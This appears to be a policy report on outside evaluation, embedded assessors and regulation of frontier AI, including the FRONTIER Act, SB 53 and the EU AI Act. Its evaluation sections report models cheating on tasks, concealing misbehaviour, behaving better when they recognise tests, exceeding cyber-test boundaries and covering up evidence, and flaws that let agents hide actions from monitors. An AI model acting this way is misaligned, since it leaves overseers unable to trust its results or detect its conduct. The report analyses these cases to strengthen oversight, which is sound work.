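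OpenAI has gone beyond a statement of principle by publishing how its models' perplexity has changed over time, which is useful information for its competitors. Altman and Brockman also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and ask other companies to make the same commitment. Any company could do so and continue as before, because no test result would show that it had broken its word. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what part governments would play. The published perplexity figures come from OpenAI's internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

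## What can an outside evaluator ask for, and how far can its results be trusted?

To check OpenAI's perplexity figures, an outsider would need the models, the text OpenAI measured them on, and permission to publish a different answer. An evaluator needs similar things to check what the benefits agency can't, such as how the developer trained the model behind the agent. Before the agency accepts such findings as evidence at its gate, it needs to know what access the evaluator had.

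### Five things an evaluator needs

An evaluator has to know exactly which version it is testing. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, tried to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. They assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, but OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. When they published a summary on 22 October, OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches. Their findings are therefore good evidence of gaps in the version they tested, but much weaker evidence about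 the updated system.

Evaluators also need enough time, because their first impression of a flaw can be wrong. In July 2025, testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent under a voluntary agreement. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two vulnerabilities and at first thought no attacker could use them. After further analysis, they built an attack that worked about half the time.

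A lack of time can also lower the quality of the analysis. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

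Third, outside evaluators need access to the model without its usual restrictions. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) got access to the final model, to a version without safeguards, and to the raw chain of thought. A model that refuses to plan a cyberattack may be unable to plan one, or may only have learned to refuse. Testing the version without safeguards shows which. The raw chain of thought can show whether the model solved a task or found the answer somewhere. The Hugging Face investigators could read what the agents had done, but they could not query the model involved to test whether the agents would do it again.

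Fourth, the evaluator must know which safeguards were on during the test and which will be on in live use. OpenAI (2026) explains that some outside cyber tests use lowered safeguards to measure what a model can do, so they don't show how the public version ordinarily behaves. The opposite mistake would be worse for the benefits agency, whose vendor might present a clean evaluation that depended on a filter the agency's version doesn't have.

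Finally, an outside evaluator needs the freedom to publish its results. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about the evaluation. METR states that it changed no conclusion because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If companies can block unfavorable reports, the public can't learn much from seeing only favorable ones.

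A buyer can't force a developer to grant any of this, but it can refuse to count an evaluation that lacked it:

> The supplier submits an outside evaluation of the exact model version in its bid. The evaluator states how long it tested the model, which safeguards were on, whether it read the model's full reasoning, and what it asked for but did not get. The evaluator was free to publish its conclusions without the developer's approval. If any of this is missing, the agency treats the evaluation as not submitted.

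### One version, one use, one setting

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that a finding should apply only within a boundary the evaluator has written down. The boundary specifies the version, the connected tools, the permitted uses, the people affected, and whatever the evaluator did not examine. If a company uses one model both to draft emails and to screen job applicants, a good result for the emails is almost no evidence that the screening is fair.

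METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February 2026. The review applies to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. This finding concerned the report's argument, so the models might still have been as safe as Anthropic thought, but readers had less reason to believe it.

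Evaluating a system in use requires information from both the developer and the organisation that uses it. The developer knows how it trained the model, and the benefits agency knows how often caseworkers override the agent. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's unemployment insurance agency failed to give the state auditor all the data it requested about the agency's algorithmic system on time. The agency depended on an outside developer for the data, and the failure delayed the audits.

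Findings also go out of date quickly. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading company's model releases at about two months, so an evaluator who spends four months on one model may not report until two newer ones are out.

### Evaluators inside the company

One response is to let evaluators work inside the company all the time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get roughly the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee who does similar work. Most outside tests have instead used an API, which lets the tester send the model questions and get answers. A tester can learn a lot about a model this way, but can't see whether employees respond to alerts or whether agents have more permissions than they need.

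Inspectors already work on site in nuclear plants, banks and meat factories. In March 2026, in the first embedded assessment of an AI company, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That is a lot for one person to find, which suggests there were more in the parts the pilot didn't cover.

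In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive promised them "employee-like access". The companies have since agreed to very different terms. The Anthropic entries below come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and the OpenAI entries come from thezvi and Mother Jones.

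| Evaluator | Task | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people examine risks, incidents and the company's practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can make narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope | Needs Anthropic's approval |
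| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months on whether models could covertly work against their developers | OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to and can withhold information for security or commercial reasons | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | No public results about internal-only models |
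| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", without a definition | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |

METR is also due to study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed.

In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees,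 that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

Whether these limits matter depends on the question. Transluce can probably judge a set of alignment tests without reading Slack. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. To check that, an evaluator would need to hear from people OpenAI had not chosen. An employee who knows that managers ignored an alert is unlikely to say so with the company listening.

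Some employees may have become more cautious about talking to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for violating its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account. Whoever is right, colleagues who saw the dismissals have a reason to tell evaluators less. METR has proposed private staff interviews, which would help if the company cannot find out who said what.

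An embedded evaluator who discovers something urgent also needs to know whom to tell. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a named senior employee be responsible for responding, that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body, and that the worst concerns eventually go to a government agency if the company does not deal with them. Without such a route, a risky training run could continue while the evaluator negotiates the wording of a report.

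### The dispute over publication

Anthropic's Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text and said its practice was to redact confidential information.

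METR's report of 5 November on Anthropic shows how much evidence a company can redact even when the evaluator controls its conclusions. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, a year of work now achieves what took 16 months in that earlier period, and at the high end, what took three years. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Without that evidence, readers cannot judge which end of the range is closer to the truth.

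Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster and so increase the risk METR was worried about. That is a good reason to keep the details from the public. Companies also have some reason to worry about leaks from METR, which disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. METR believes no sensitive information got out.

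Neither concern justifies keeping the evidence from whoever decides at a gate. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full findings to the company, the body overseeing evaluators and, where corrective action is needed, a regulator or court. A customer would get the findings relevant to its own use, and the public would get a statement of the result, its boundary and its limitations. The benefits agency could then learn how the model handles benefit claims without learning how the developer trained it. This works only if someone other than the company decides what counts as confidential, because the company may try to withhold embarrassing findings by calling them trade secrets.

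### Who pays the evaluator, and who chooses it

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a licensed or designated outside body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues want such bodies to replace the current system, in which AI companies choose their evaluators and often pay them. They compare the current system to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

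Shopping around weakens even evaluators who are honest. If each of four evaluators would wrongly pass a bad system 20% of the time, a company that can try them in turn and publish only the best result will get its pass with probability

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

even though nobody has lowered a standard.

As a remedy, the paper proposes that companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund. An administrator controlled by neither the companies nor the IVOs would choose the evaluator and pay it from the fund. The evaluator would file a plan before testing and be paid for completing the agreed work, whatever the result. It could not sell advice to the companies it evaluates. A company could object to an evaluator over a conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not pick a more lenient one. An arbitrator would settle disputes between the company and the evaluator over access, and "insufficient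 evidence" would be a valid finding, so a company could gain nothing by withholding documents.

A separate body would decide who qualifies as an IVO but would not conduct evaluations itself. It would designate each IVO for particular kinds of work, so expertise in classroom tutors would not qualify an IVO to assess cyberattacks. It would re-examine a sample of finished evaluations and could withdraw the designation of any IVO whose work was poor.

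Most of these bodies don't exist yet, and a compulsory fund needs a law. Evaluators can also depend on companies for more than money. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them, which the companies could withdraw. There are few qualified evaluators, and many of them share friends, employers and ideas about risk with the staff of the companies they examine. A fund would not change that, at least until it had trained new people. Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest, since two of them run an initiative that develops evaluation methods and would benefit from a larger market. Their case for separating payment from the choice of evaluator is still sound, because it rests on what happened in other industries.

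California has adopted one part of this design. SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets organisations earn IVO designation from the state's Government Operations Agency by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Organisations that want to act as IVOs need the designation by 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

SB 813 does not oblige any developer, or any organisation that uses AI, to get an evaluation. A company that expects a bad result can simply not ask for one. The law therefore creates qualified inspectors without creating a gate. Buyers could add the missing part by accepting only products that a designated IVO has examined for the intended use. Connecticut's pilot scheme, which allows up to five IVOs, offers companies a reason to volunteer, since a verified company can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil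 case. (Illinois will require audits of large developers from 2028, which the next section covers.)

### Examining the organisation as well as the model

A designated evaluator still has to work out what to ask. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for ordinary AI systems in companies and public agencies. The paper uses "assurance" to mean a review of both a system's results and how people built it, while an "audit" mainly looks at results after deployment.

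The method has four components. A responsibility matrix sets out who should do what at each stage, from the decision to build the system to monitoring it in use. An interview protocol lists questions for each group involved, including leaders, developers, users and the people affected. The evaluator then rates the system against a maturity matrix, a table of good practices, and writes up the findings and recommended improvements in a standard report. At the benefits agency, the evaluator might learn from the interviews that nobody is responsible for reading the monitor's alerts, which no test of the agent would show.

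Kim and colleagues tried the method on a tool that tags business documents in a large private firm and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the method is comprehensive, usable in different organisations, and able to find problems specific to each system. They also learned that the method needs to be flexible and that the timing of a review matters.

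The evidence is thin, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The people who designed the method also ran both trials, and the experts only gave their opinions of it. A better test would be to give the same system to two teams, one with the method and one without, and compare the faults they find. Kim and colleagues also don't try to show that a better process causes better results.

The method would need two changes before it could serve as a gate. Someone would have to decide in advance which ratings block deployment, since a low rating otherwise leads only to a recommendation. The evaluator's constructive role would also have to change, because an evaluator who recommends a repair and then checks it is judging its own advice. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an IVO describe the problem and the evidence that would show the company had solved it, without saying how to solve it.

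### Three scores for one model

Full access doesn't guarantee a clear result. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, either by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using strategies the task prohibited. The result depended on how METR counted those attempts.

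| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting cheating as failure can make the model look less capable than it is, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most at this level. All three figures also depend on METR having noticed the cheating.

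Suppose a gate required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about a working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would avoid that requirement under METR's standard method but not under the other two. If the decision rule did not specify how to treat cheating, the company could choose a method after seeing the results.

METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI had supplied the benchmark scores, so this part of the outside evaluation depended on the company's own testing.

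The cheating was much clearer evidence about behaviour than about capability. A model that breaks a task's rules to get a better score fails the benefits agency's checklist item on gaming targets, whatever its time horizon.

### When the model knows that it is a test

GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about the environment METR had put it in. Apollo Research and OpenAI had measured the effect of such awareness a year earlier, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information a user needed. In tests, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13% of the time before training and 0.4% afterwards.

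The researchers could not rule out that some of this improvement came from the models recognising tests. The models' reasoning often mentioned that someone might be testing them, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions and that a lack of it increased them.

The effect on a pass can be estimated. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *p* in live use but never when it recognises a test, which it does in a share *a* of test runs. Testers then see misbehaviour at a rate of only (1 − *a*)*p*. After *n* clean runs, the upper bound on the live rate is no longer about 3/*n* but

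*p*ₘₐₓ ≈ 3 / (*n*(1 − *a*))

With 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 1 in 1,000 if the model never recognises a test, 1 in 500 if it recognises about half of them, as Astra did, and 1 in 100 if it recognises 90%. The formula assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise the test in every run. If it recognises exactly the runs in which it would otherwise misbehave, clean runs can't establish a bound, however many there are.

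Evaluators estimate *a* partly by reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI reported that monitorability fell with Astra, which made this method less reliable. If a model stops mentioning tests in its reasoning, it may no longer detect them, or it may still detect them without mentioning them.

Lower monitorability also more directly weakens a pass as evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden tendency to misbehave. If a monitor would catch that tendency 90% of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If the monitor would catch it only half the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 5%.

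### Why a failure usually tells more than a pass

A safe model should rarely fail a well-made test, but an unsafe one can pass in several ways: it may recognise the test, the dangerous situation may not come up, or the monitor may miss what the model did. Suppose an unsafe model fails the test 30% of the time and a safe one fails it 5% of the time. An evaluator who starts out 50% confident that a model is unsafe should become about 86% confident if it fails, but should drop only to about 42% if it passes.

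When a system fails a test, other people can also read the record, repeat the run and argue about what it means. A pass gives them less to examine, because it consists of many runs in which no failure appeared.

A failed test can also mislead. A broken test environment can make a safe action look like a violation, and a failure with safeguards switched off may never occur in the product. In a capability test, a high score is good evidence that a model can do something dangerous, but a low score may mean that the model can't do it, that it didn't use its full ability, or that the testers used it badly. The gate therefore allows a release on the weaker evidence in both kinds of test, since it requires either no failures in a safety test or a low score in a capability test.

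METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults, which included cheating and concealing misbehaviour, were visible. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring and its own testing caught these, they would probably also catch worse tendencies. METR would be more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

This makes sense as a judgement about detection, but it creates a problem for a gate, because no result can count in a model's favour if faults count against it and their absence is suspicious. To solve this, the evaluator has to find out why the faults disappeared. A developer would have a believable explanation if it had repaired the tasks that rewarded cheating, but not if it had penalised suspicious reasoning during training. The strongest argument for embedded evaluators is METR's claim that a normal pre-release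 evaluation can't settle this question, because the answer requires deep access to internal systems.

### What can make a pass worth more

Evaluators can make their tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real work, with personal details changed, and running them on a close copy of the live system. This lowers *a* in the formula above, though nobody can be sure by how much. Realistic tests also carry risks. In August OpenAI disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents where its models went beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests. A realistic test needs strong containment, which can itself be a sign to the model that it's being tested.

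Evaluators can also combine different kinds of evidence. If two checks each miss half of all bad models and their mistakes are unrelated, only a quarter of bad models will get past both. If both checks depend on reading the chain of thought, they may miss the same models, in which case the second adds almost nothing. A better combination would be a behavioural test, a review of the training data and rewards, and a study of the model's internal workings like Goodfire's, since hiding its reasoning isn't enough for a model to pass the last two.

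Longer testing helps evaluators find rare failures and gives them time to follow up odd results, as CAISI's testers did, but it does little about a model that recognises every test. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment instead, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a targeted investigation after any serious incident. Evaluators could then see how a model behaves when employees give it real work over several months, when good behaviour is much harder to fake than during an afternoon of testing.

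The final reply is to keep monitoring after release. Live use is the only completely realistic setting, but a failure there can hurt someone, and the monitor has to keep working even if the agent tries to tamper with it. In October METR called for companies to protect the tools that record what AI systems do as carefully as they protect critical security systems, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. If the outside evaluation is good, the benefits agency could start using the agent under supervision, then wait for months of live records, kept in a log the agent can't change, before giving it more freedom.

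## What can a regulator require, and when can it say no?

An outside evaluator can warn people about a system and a buyer can refuse to pay for it, but the developer can still sell it to somebody else. A regulator can bar the system from the whole market, if the law allows. The table lists the powers a regulator can have, from weakest to strongest.

| Power | Example |
|---|---|
| Ask for information | The European Commission can demand technical documents from the developer of a general-purpose model |
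| Require publication | California makes large developers publish a safety framework |
| Require an audit | Illinois will require one a year from 2028 |
| Test the system itself | The Commission can evaluate a model through an API or its source code |
| Order changes | The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk |
| Withdraw a system from the market | In 2023 an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to switch off ChatGPT there for about four weeks |
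| Refuse entry | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a high-risk medical device off the market |

A regulator can learn about a system from documents, audits and tests, but these stop nothing unless the regulator also has the power to order changes, withdraw the system or refuse it. Italy's authority used general data protection law, not an AI law, to order OpenAI to make changes, including better information for users and age checks. OpenAI made changes and switched ChatGPT back on.

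### Approval before sale, or action after release

The FDA reviews the riskiest devices, such as replacement heart valves, before anyone can sell them. The manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and without that evidence the device stays off the market. If a regulator can act only after release, a product without such evidence stays on sale until somebody proves there is a problem.

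Suppose an AI agent that processes benefits claims fails on one claim in 1,000, and a regulator takes eight months to detect the problem and withdraw the agent. At 100,000 claims a month, the agent will have failed on about 800 claims by then. Requiring approval before sale could have prevented those failures, but it would also have delayed every good agent while the regulator tested it.

Approval is only as good as the evidence it requires. Most medium-risk devices that need FDA review, including the great majority of those with AI, take an easier route in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. DePuy's ASR hip implant reached US patients this way. The company recalled it worldwide in 2010, after data showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. Comparing the implant with older products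 had not established how long it would last.

To handle updates, the FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a plan that describes future changes to its software, the tests for each change and the results that count as a pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but significant changes outside the plan still need one. A vendor that updates its agent every month could work under such a plan, so the regulator could concentrate on new models.

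### Executive Order 14409: 30 days and no veto

The US has no comparable gate for frontier models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which instead offers developers a voluntary review.

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities.
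2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

No step allows the government to refuse a release. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. Its only threshold for review is for cyber capability, so a model that deceives its users but is bad at hacking would not qualify.

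Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft of the order would have made the review mandatory, and that a later one allowed 90 days. Mondaq's legal analysis suggests that participation may be nearly compulsory in practice, since a developer that declines risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. That pressure might get the government access to a model, but it doesn't oblige the company to fix anything the government finds.

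Informal pressure can also be abused. The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. He had some reason to worry, because the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

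The administration finalised the framework in August, which an official confirmed to CBS News without giving details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). According to Wang (2026), the White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework (*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the review had delayed any model.

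Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models on them. It is harder to justify secrecy about the procedure, such as who reviews a model and what happens after a bad result. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) notes that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. The big companies had read the rules and could prepare for the review, while smaller competitors had to guess what it would involve.

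### The White House accord

At the end of September, Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding. The companies promised to set up internal teams to monitor their models' capabilities, work with independent outside auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee the teams (iDNES.cz, 2026, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*).

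On 3 December, government officials met Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX and agreed deadlines for some of this. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim to" have its board committee review compliance by the same date.

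The dates make the accord easier to check, since by February anyone can ask which companies have hired an auditor. But the auditors may start a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The published commitments also don't require a company to hold back a model that fails. If an auditor finds that a model gets into systems it shouldn't, the company still decides whether to release it.

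### The FRONTIER Act: a power to stop, with the burden on the government

The strongest bipartisan federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and adds duties as companies grow. The table is based on the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which describes the bill as introduced in July.

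| Developer | Size, including affiliates, over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a transparency report when deploying a model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit; register with the government |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) for continuing assessment |

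A company has to meet both figures to move up a tier. A well-funded laboratory with no products would have almost no revenue, so it could spend billions on a dangerous model without needing a framework or an audit.

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) is a bill that addresses several weaknesses of today's outside evaluations. Under the bill, a developer can't make an auditor's payment depend on the result. The IVO reports to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and must describe any limits on its access. Its assessment also covers the company's internal use of its models.

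A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so a company with terrible safety practices could still file one and pass this gate. The penalty for operating without one is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. For a company that has spent $1 billion on AI over three years, that is about 1% of its average yearly AI spending.

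Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary finding, and that order would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day.

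These orders have good protections against abuse. Each must state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can get a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order. After that, the developer can go to court. These protections would address much of Londoño's worry about officials who want to punish a company.

The protections also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a model, as NASA put it on the engineers who wanted to delay Challenger the night before its launch. The safety testers' doubts about Astra would not have been enough for an order, because uncertainty is not a finding of imminent catastrophe. The bill would make section 8 the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on these grounds, so no other federal agency could set a lower threshold.

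The bill is far from becoming law. By early September, it had only been introduced and referred to committee, both on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan has since been rewriting it, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The current Congress ends in early January, so a sponsor will have to introduce the bill again.

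One of those changes, to the bill's limits on state law, could matter more to gates than anything else in the bill. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that Trahan's revision of 19 November would let stricter state laws survive. At a panel covered in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, argued that differing state rules are especially expensive for smaller businesses. That is a fair objection to 50 different reporting forms, but a weaker one to stricter rules for frontier developers, since few of them are small.

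Several other proposals go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a safety agency. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Trump, who says nobody should slow AI down, can veto what they pass.

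### California, New York and Illinois

Until Congress acts, the only US laws written for frontier developers are state laws. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, has been the model for the others. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind it. Regulating AI early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. It lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose what they do, and gives public bodies some means of checking.

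Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a framework and review it every year. Before they release or modify a frontier model, they must publish a report on its capabilities, its intended uses and the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and employees who report catastrophic risks are protected from retaliation.

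SB 53 makes it unlawful to release a model without a report, but it sets no level of risk at which a company must hold a model back, even if the report is worrying. The law does hold companies to their own frameworks, so a company could be sued for releasing a model it had promised to withhold. This makes a strict framework a legal liability, and a careful lawyer might advise the company to promise less. The company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. If a company earned $10 million a day from a model, it would make enough to pay a $1 million penalty in under two and a half hours.

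Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for lacking any systematic way to verify compliance. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues view the law more favourably, but they also want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI, and they don't think regulation should stop at SB 53. Some contributors to their report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well but also have a stake in it.

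New York came closest to a real gate. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable risk" would have been hard to define, but the prohibition would have given the state grounds to challenge a release whatever the company had promised. Negotiations with the governor removed the prohibition and brought the law much closer to California's. From 1 January 2027, the law will require published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, with a new state office to receive them.

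California does not require independent audits, but Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have one every year from 2028. An auditor could find, for example, that a company had skipped a test its framework required. But a bad audit does not by itself block a model, and the yearly schedule would make that difficult anyway. A company that releases a model every two months would release six between audits, so the auditor would mostly be examining decisions the company had already made.

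### The EU's high-risk systems: a gate that vendors mostly guard themselves

The European Union's AI Act has a gate before sale for "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, and AI for listed uses such as hiring, education and policing. The list also covers agents that evaluate people's claims for public benefits.

Before a vendor can sell a high-risk system in the EU, the system has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the AI Act's requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The vendor then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, unless it planned the change and documented it in the first assessment.

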